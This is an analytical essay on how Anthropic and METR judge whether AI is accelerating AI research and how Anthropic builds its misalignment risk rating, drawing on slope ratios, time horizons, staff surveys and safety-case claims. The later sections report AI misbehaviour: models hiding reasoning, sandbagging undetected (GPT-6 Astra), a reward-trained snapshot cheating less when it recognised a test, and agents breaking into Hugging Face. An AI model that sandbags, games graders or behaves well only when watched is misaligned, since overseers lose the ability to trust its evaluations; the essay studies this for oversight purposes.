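The slope ratio compares Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress. Attributing the difference to AI requires comparing recent progress with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. The two claims are easy to confuse because they use the same graph and often the same number. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI assistance. Even a perfectly measured slope ratio could not confirm or refute that statement.

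In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct was that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the models of the time had given no significant help. If they were right, this nearly settles the question for that model. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

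Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview's score reflects work that people did with earlier models, and that its own contribution would appear only in its successors' scores. That is correct, but it makes the slope ratio a poor early warning. If a new model doubled the pace of research, the graph would show it only after Anthropic had trained and tested further models. For the same reason, Opus 4.7's place near the old line doesn't show that Mythos Preview failed to speed up research.

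Anthropic's next reason was that several early claims of major discoveries by the model had proved less significant when staff checked them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it had followed up only the positive claims and so could not have found contributions everyone had overlooked.

The remaining reason was Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Technical staff put their productivity gain from the model at around fourfold, but research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than that. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or around fortyfold.

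Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower requirement. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. A model's capability, in her account, is the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If compute grows as before, efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labor and experimental compute matter equally in finding those gains, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor:

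labor needed = 2.5² to 3², or roughly 6 to 9 times

She gives a range of 4 to 9 to allow for other uncertainties. She adds that keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor as the easy ideas run out, so the figure may now be about 10.

Cotra's model supports Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain in labor would double the rate of discovery and raise the overall pace by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. But her estimate puts the company much closer to the threshold. The exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25 to 0.3, instead of 0.5, for the threshold to require a 40-fold gain with her other assumptions unchanged. Anthropic didn't give its exponent in the card, and Cotra chose hers for simplicity. The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would really be indifferent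 between having Mythos Preview and having all its technical staff work four hours for every one. Cotra's formula applies only to gains roughly equivalent to multiplying staff hours.

### METR's November review

METR had complained in its review of the February risk report that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

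Brinsa writes that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about 2 rather than below 2. This criticism is fair. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify telling readers only that the factor is below 2.

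In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger is high. Claims that risk is low and that the threshold has not been crossed therefore need separate evidence.

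The wording of the threshold leaves room for disagreement. An earlier version of the policy, which Anthropic quotes in the Opus 4.8 card, required "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. Under the version in force since July, as Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Counting expected progress and requiring only a plausible cause both make the threshold easier to cross. A company that estimates its current pace at just under double, and thinks its models are still getting more useful for research, would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect a doubling.

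METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but Brinsa notes that part of that period may have been relatively slow for Anthropic. If the company had an earlier, faster period that counts as sustained, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the entire doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that by October AI was responsible for about 80% of it, with other factors, perhaps including hiring, making up the rest. With a ratio of 1.9, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A strict reader could say that this falls short of a doubling, but Cotra concluded from the same report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic stated in the registration document for its planned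 share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a second way to measure a trend. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human working time. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a task that takes a person time t,

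chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where a larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that both figures come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the other.

The method needs tasks that models fail. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but Mythos Preview's measured horizon was still above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that METR considers its measurements in that range too unreliable for precise comparisons or extrapolation, though the tasks could still reveal a much more capable model.

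As a simplified example, suppose a model solves 25 of 31 tasks that take 12 hours each, and β is 1. Its horizon is 12 × 25/6, or 50 hours. If it had solved three more, the horizon would be 112 hours, and with three fewer it would be 29. A reported doubling from 50 to 100 hours could therefore come from solving just two or three more tasks. The horizon also depends on the token budget, as AISI found when it raised the budget for its cyber tasks.

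The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, so a longer horizon does not show that a model has become better at deciding what to research. The AECI has much the same weakness. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician predicted horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 from AECI scores read off a graph, because Anthropic had published no table. The prediction for Mythos Preview is hard to check because METR's estimate is in the unreliable range. Even if the two measures agreed, both could be wrong about research ability, since they fail to measure many of the same things.

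METR now relies on other evidence as well. The full title of its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. That evidence may be enough to rank two models, but it doesn't provide a number to add to a trend line.

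### Old conclusions and new models

Anthropic's August risk report covers the company's models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2, according to Mowshowitz. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported its publication on August 14, thirty days later. METR's review followed 113 days after July 15. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. METR's own observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23 but came out on November 9.

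These delays matter more when progress is faster. If METR's ratio of 1.9 is right, 113 days now bring as much progress as about seven months did at the old pace. Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between risk reports, so with a month's delay in publication, the latest report could describe models that are seven months old. dprkay gives a slope of about 29 AECI points a year for METR's recent trend. At that rate, the frontier would move about 17 points in seven months, compared with a step of about 8 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

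In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reasoned that the model was below the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below that threshold. This argument is sound if the weaker model is weaker at every relevant skill. A single index can't show that, because a model with a lower score may still be better at one dangerous skill.

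The way a company deploys a model can also change the risk. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview but released Opus 4.8 to the public, so it expanded its misalignment assessment to cover the danger that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions within governments. It rated the overall risk the same as before, but needed a new argument to support that rating.

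A conclusion about an older model is less secure when applied to a stronger one. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites the August report to explain its increased uncertainty about risk, although it says these models have the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released. The August report can supply the framework, but evidence that the new models are safe has to come from new tests.

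Anthropic was more explicit in its pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered models from summer 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion also held for future models within a specified scope. Readers can use such a scope to check whether the conclusion still applies to a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, gives its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, at the top.

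### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecast can be checked if it specifies a quantity, a date and a probability, and if somebody later scores it. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold has none of these. The statement is consistent with the company meeting the threshold next month or never meeting it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the new trend would continue, which is honest but can't be scored either.

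Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate for October was about 2 times, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast now looks too low. Because he gave numbers, others can see how low it looks, and he can correct whatever led him to it.

FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold for automated AI research by late 2027. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and this forecast would score 0.49 if DeepMind reports a crossing and 0.09 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but twenty or thirty would show whether events given a 30% chance happen about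 30% of the time. Because the forecast is about a reported crossing, the question could also resolve as "no" if DeepMind crossed the threshold but didn't report it.

A forecast of the AECI needs an especially careful definition of what is being predicted, because Anthropic refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. A usable forecast might give a 70% chance that, by April 30, 2027, the slope since October 2025 will be at least twice the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmarks and method would be fixed on the day of the forecast. Anthropic could later report the result on this fixed version alongside whichever index it prefers at that point.

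Anthropic already makes some forecasts of this type. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists predictions of a future model's metrics among the internal data Anthropic showed it. If the forecasts are too sensitive to publish right away, Anthropic could give them to an outside reviewer before training ends and publish them with the results when the model is released.

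## Staff surveys and expert interviews

Companies also use their employees' opinions and forecasts as evidence about models they have already built. In February 2026, Anthropic's AI research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that month that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees.

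Anthropic turned to its staff because most of its automated tests were saturated. It had treated a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks as ruling out the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, making low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. The company could have written harder tests, but it thought measuring a model's effect on real work might be more efficient and ultimately more accurate.

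Employees can also notice things that tests miss, because test tasks have to be self-contained and easy to grade, and most jobs are not. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity or understand the organization's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Several said that it had the "raw power" for entry-level work, and that it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help.

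Some of these answers are better grounded than others. An employee who says the model lost track of a large codebase is describing something that happened. Employees estimating how much faster the model makes them have to imagine doing the same work without it. To predict what it could do after three months of better tools, they have to imagine tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic's most important question required a prediction of this kind.

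### The Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether modest improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained in the system card that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

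At first, 11 of the 16 said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote in the card that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

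In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could fully automate entry-level roles. Their first answers appear only about 170 pages later. In its February risk report, Anthropic left out the first answers and wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It rated the risk from automated research as very low because of the model's limited capabilities, and the survey was its main evidence for those limits.

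Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would matter. It expected that a model over the threshold would get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas. Without a rule, nobody can say whether five out of 16, almost a third, would have counted as many. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wondered whether it would have taken more than one positive answer.

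He also suspected that the follow-up might have amounted to reminding five people how important it was not to say yes. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But contacting only the five who said yes could skew the result even without pressure. Suppose three of the 16 really believed that replacement was likely, and each person had a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, five people would say yes, of whom 2.4 would mean it. Follow-up would correct the other 2.6 but miss the 0.6 who meant yes and said no. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by asking all 16 to confirm their answers.

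### METR's review

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the risk report's section on automated research. One covered the report as METR had received it, and the other accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR found that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may have been right about what the person thought, but its wording, "none of the participants believed", was still inaccurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes saying instead that one participant did not directly answer, and that after follow-up the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

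The answer options were a larger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR called this an extremely wide range and concluded that the survey could not show that the capability was very unlikely.

METR also thought the framing might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy at the time. At the top, Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. This statement mentions both possible outcomes, and METR thought it reasonable to tell people what a survey was for. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". That label is harder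 to defend, because employees saw the expected answer before choosing their own. METR considered both the framing and the small number of respondents minor issues.

Anthropic also left the word "modest" out of the risk report's description of the scaffolding improvements that employees had considered. Someone could believe that larger improvements would be enough but modest ones would not. Anthropic wrote in the system card that some respondents felt the model would already meet the threshold with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling".

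METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, more neutral wording, and a better description of how employees had used the model and for how long. It suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research, because these might give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any of the relevant sciences. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The outside evidence took months to accumulate, so Anthropic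 could not have used it to decide whether to release the model in February.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and by restoring the word "modest". METR removed those two criticisms from the second version of its review, but kept its objections to the answer options and to relying on staff opinion.

### What fifteen negative answers can show

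Suppose Anthropic had chosen 15 employees at random from a large staff, and all of them had said no. If a share p of the whole staff would say yes, the chance of getting 15 negative answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Up to about 18% of all staff could therefore hold the opposite view. If the sixteenth person had said yes, the limit would rise to about 26%. The first answers give an estimate of five out of 16, or 31%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 59%. These figures are only a rough guide because Anthropic chose people partly to cover different roles, not purely at random.

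The survey figures also measure staff opinion, not the probability that the model has the capability. If every employee thought there was a 40% chance that it did, they would all choose "unlikely", and the share saying yes would be zero. Surveying a thousand people would lower the upper limit on that share from 18% to 0.3%, but Anthropic would still not know whether its staff thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

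Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic asked the wrong question. He writes that if an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, the company should treat it as over, because judging something unlikely isn't enough to rule it out. People can disagree about whether 10% is the right cut-off, since precautions have drawbacks, but the survey couldn't have supported any cut-off below 50%.

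Colleagues may also make the same mistake. Suppose a model could replace a researcher, and each of 15 employees had an independent 30% chance of noticing. At least one of them would notice 99.5% of the time. But if the ability appeared only with a scaffold that none of them had used, all 15 would miss it. This was a realistic concern for Opus 4.6, because its best speedup on the code task was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with the experimental one. Anthropic did not say in the card whether the respondents had tried the experimental scaffold. METR was especially skeptical that people could judge the most that elicitation might achieve with a model they had not used much.

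Anthropic did not use the survey result to avoid the main precautions. It already had the security that the threshold required, and it prepared a sabotage risk report because it was uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. Critics sometimes implied that more depended on the survey. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote *Declare and Justify*, called the reliance on it "crazy" and against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. The "very low" rating in the February risk report is more open to criticism, because the survey was its main support.

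### Whether developers can judge their own speed

Anthropic's employees also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered and only one person said 700%, the mean would be about 115% without that person. With so few respondents, the median is the safer figure to quote, but it still reflects only what employees believe.

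METR has tested beliefs of this kind in a randomized trial. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

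The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's survey was too reassuring. The trial's developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees did too, Opus 4.6 was less useful than they said, and their doubts about replacement would be easier to believe. But predicting what a model could do with new tools differs from judging one's own speed, and people might overestimate how much a model helps today while underestimating what better scaffolding would add. The trial also used early-2025 tools, and its developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute.

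METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February follow-up, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

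METR considers these results an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study probably missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the real speedup was larger. Some developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

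The later data suggest that developers may at least be able to tell where AI helps more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. If that difference is real, surveys may be more useful for ranking tasks by how much AI helps than for measuring the speedup. For the same reason, one of the more useful results of Anthropic's survey may be that no respondent saw a bigger improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

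METR still thinks well-chosen questions could be informative if researchers combine them with studies of how people spend their time. It is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and experiments in which everyone does the same tasks. An AI company could run these experiments more easily than METR, because it can assign work to its employees instead of persuading volunteers to work without AI for an afternoon.

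### Interviews in the August risk report

By August, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. When five people gave similar answers in February, Anthropic checked whether they had understood the question. Anthropic had since replaced the entry-level threshold with the current one, which a model doesn't cross just by replacing junior staff, so it could accept the engineers' answers and still conclude that its models were below the threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that the pace of progress had not doubled.

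Anthropic also looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and weapons development. In February it had treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in general. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It suggested that experts' experience of trying to automate their own work could help support that argument. Interviews with people in those fields can provide some of this evidence.

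The robotics estimate shows how little a single interview can establish. One interviewee thought AI was speeding up robotics research by 10%, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had no other evidence. We can't measure how much experts disagree from one answer. The developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work by far more than ten percentage points, and this interviewee was estimating its effect on a whole field. It is also unclear what the 10% includes, though Mowshowitz presumes it leaves out AI systems operating the robots themselves.

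Interviews are more useful when people give reasons that others can check. In biotechnology, interviewees said language models had not yet shortened the development cycle much because physical work remained the bottleneck and people had not redesigned their workflow around AI. A reader can ask how long a particular experiment takes and whether any laboratory has reorganized its work. Mowshowitz accepts that the bottlenecks are real but expects people in the field to underestimate future progress, which would be unsurprising if they judge AI by how it fits their existing routines.

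Questions about past events, such as those Anthropic asked the people behind the advances that led to Mythos Preview, are even easier to check. Their memories could be wrong or self-serving, but messages, code and experiment logs could confirm who had the idea and when. No such records exist for how quickly robotics would have advanced without AI.

### What to publish with a survey

A company can publish enough for readers to judge a survey without naming the participants. Anthropic could have added most of what was missing from its account of the Opus 4.6 survey in a few lines.

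| What readers need | What was available for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Exact wording, including the title and introduction | Anthropic paraphrased the question and left out "modest"; METR quoted parts of the original |
| All answer options | METR revealed that the lowest option covered every chance below 50% |
| Who answered, how Anthropic chose them, and how much they had used the model | Anthropic gave the number and types of role, but not each person's experience with the model |
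| First answers | Anthropic gave them in the system card but not in the risk report |
| Changed answers, and whom the company contacted | Anthropic described the follow-up in the card; METR revealed the missing answer |

The risk report could have said: "Eleven of 16 employees first put the chance of replacement below 50%, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. We followed up with only those last five. Four then put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer." This is longer than Anthropic's version, but it would show readers how much the result depended on the follow-up.

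Companies that let employees enter percentages should also publish them. Anthropic's question had a three-month limit, so the company could have scored the answers in May. If nobody had managed to turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in researcher by then, an employee who forecast 1% would have had a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who forecast 49% would have had a score of 0.24. With the options Anthropic used, both employees would have been right that it was unlikely, and the company would have learned nothing about whose judgment to trust for the next model.

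## How overall risk ratings are reached

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". It reached this rating by combining test scores, experience with earlier models, a record of incidents and many judgment calls. A safety case is the most explicit method for doing this, and Anthropic's argument is structured much like one.

### Claims, sub-claims and confidence

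A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. The developer breaks this into narrower and narrower claims until a piece of evidence can directly support each one. Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues (2024) work through an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their main claim is that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Under it they put the ways the model could cause harm, then test tasks for each, then the settings for running the tasks, and finally the results. A reader who doubts the conclusion can trace it down to the step they dispute.

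The confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how the developer combines its sub-claims. Suppose the conclusion needs four sub-claims to be true, and the developer is 90% sure of each. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or 66%, if they could fail independently, but it stays at 90% if one mistake would make all four false.

Now suppose the four are separate arguments for the same conclusion, any one of which would be enough. The chance that all four fail is 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they share a mistake. A shared mistake therefore matters most when a developer relies on several arguments to back each other up.

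Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model is unable to help much with cyber misuse. They note that developers often state the top claim as a plain yes or no when nobody can be that sure. They found confidence difficult to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. They also proposed having language models act as an expert panel, so that others could reproduce the estimates. That would make the estimates more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

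A safety case also needs a standard for the models to meet. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the existing level of risk instead of arguing that the models met a standard fixed in advance. This is a reasonable start when nobody has agreed on a standard, but it means no finding would count as a failure. The August report likewise ends with a rating.

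### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic defines misalignment for individual computations rather than whole models. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes don't count. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from all such computations despite the company's precautions.

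Nobody can calculate the overall risk directly, so Anthropic divides it into parts. It first sets aside harm from deliberately engineered misalignment, for example through poisoned training data, because it considers this risk low (Claim 8). It also sets aside harm through any route other than eight listed pathways, because it considers the list sufficient (Claim 7). The pathways include deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors in code that future models could use, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

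What remains is misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this by type. *Known* misalignment is any form that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type,

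risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm left unmitigated

Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
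| Unknown and context-dependent | "Low" for probability and harm combined (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and doubts that it helps much when nobody can measure the factors. It does help readers see where the argument is weak. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3. If that claim is wrong, the only protection left is mitigation, and Anthropic is only moderately confident in that.

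Mowshowitz doesn't accept even that much. He thinks nobody is likely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. This seems too strong, because some precautions, such as requiring approval for every code change, can stop harm from a model that nobody suspects. But he is right that discovering such misalignment would mean Anthropic had badly misunderstood its models, and Anthropic's estimate of how well the precautions work is based on that same understanding.

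He also questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident it is not being tested. It would then behave well throughout testing and badly in most of its real work, so it could do as much harm as a pervasively misaligned model.

### Measurements, experience and best guesses

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula, although Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. Anthropic often argues that it looked for a problem and did not find one, which is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden the problem.

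| Claim | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Models do badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions | Measured results, extrapolated to real work |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehavior so far, and Anthropic's view of what caused it | Observation and judgment |
| 3.1 Pervasive misalignment is unlikely, given earlier models | Anthropic found none in weaker models with similar training | Experience |
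| 3.2 It is somewhat unlikely, given adversarial training | Models that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned | Experiments, extrapolated to ordinary training |
| 3.3 It is somewhat unlikely, given these models' training | How misalignment could arise in training without showing there | Mostly reasoning |
| 3.4 It is unlikely, given the alignment assessment | Results of alignment tests | Measured results, plus a judgment about test recognition |
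| 4. Expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the arguments for Claim 3 | Experience and best guess |
| 5. Mitigation of known and context-dependent misalignment is likely | A misaligned model would probably try repeatedly and be noticed | Partly measured |
| 7. Threat modeling is sufficient | Anthropic's effort to think of other pathways | Best guess |
| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Planting it secretly is hard, and few people would want to | Best guess |

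The tests behind Claim 1 measure how well models can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their chain of thought, disguise their actions, and misbehave only on selected occasions. Anthropic's models are bad at these. But a model that was good at hiding might also hide that skill in the tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. GPT-6 Astra sandbagged without being detected when OpenAI prompted it to, which is some evidence that he is right about the trend.

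Anthropic combines four sub-claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely", into the conclusion that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". That can be valid if they are separate arguments. Suppose the probability would be 50% without them, and each one cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would cut the odds to 1 in 81, which is a probability of about 1.2%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance, after all the evidence is in, that the models can hide misalignment well enough to make all four arguments worthless. The probability is then

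0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 6%

Most of the 6% comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Improving one of the four arguments would barely change it.

For Claim 3.2, Anthropic trained some models to be pervasively misaligned and found that their misbehavior was not subtle. Anthropic infers that ordinary training is unlikely to produce misalignment on that scale, and that people would notice if it did. It became less confident of this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

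In a related experiment, still in progress when it published the report, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. Wherever there was some notion of a reward or a grader, the resulting model often did whatever would raise its score, including in settings unlike its training. Elsewhere it still looked fairly well aligned. It cheated more than usual on a set of impossible coding tasks, but significantly less when the set-up was described as a test for cheating. The same description made no significant difference to the snapshot before this training. Alignment tests that a model can recognize could therefore be most misleading for the models that behave worst. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Claim 3.4, arguing that test recognition undermines alignment assessments most if the model really is dangerously misaligned.

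Anthropic also had Claude review the chapter. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment. The review could help find gaps in the reasoning, but Claude's opinion is weak evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

The main argument for Claim 5 has four steps. A misaligned model would try more than once, many of its attempts would be within reach of Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 41% likely, and raising that to 81% requires each step to be about 95% likely. Mowshowitz has a different doubt. For the argument to hold, dangerous misbehavior would have to look distinct from the minor misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

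Claim 7 is the hardest to test, because nobody can run an experiment on pathways nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz compares the eight listed pathways to test questions that a student has already seen. If Anthropic prepared for those eight specifically, good answers to them would not show that it can handle surprises. He also objects that Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm, whereas much of the damage in OpenAI's incidents, including corruption of its training process, was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

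### Multiplying uncertain factors

Words hide how quickly uncertainty grows when factors are multiplied together. Suppose someone put numbers on one row of Anthropic's table, counting a full catastrophe as 1, and could say only that each of the three factors was between 0.01 and 0.1. The product would be somewhere between

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

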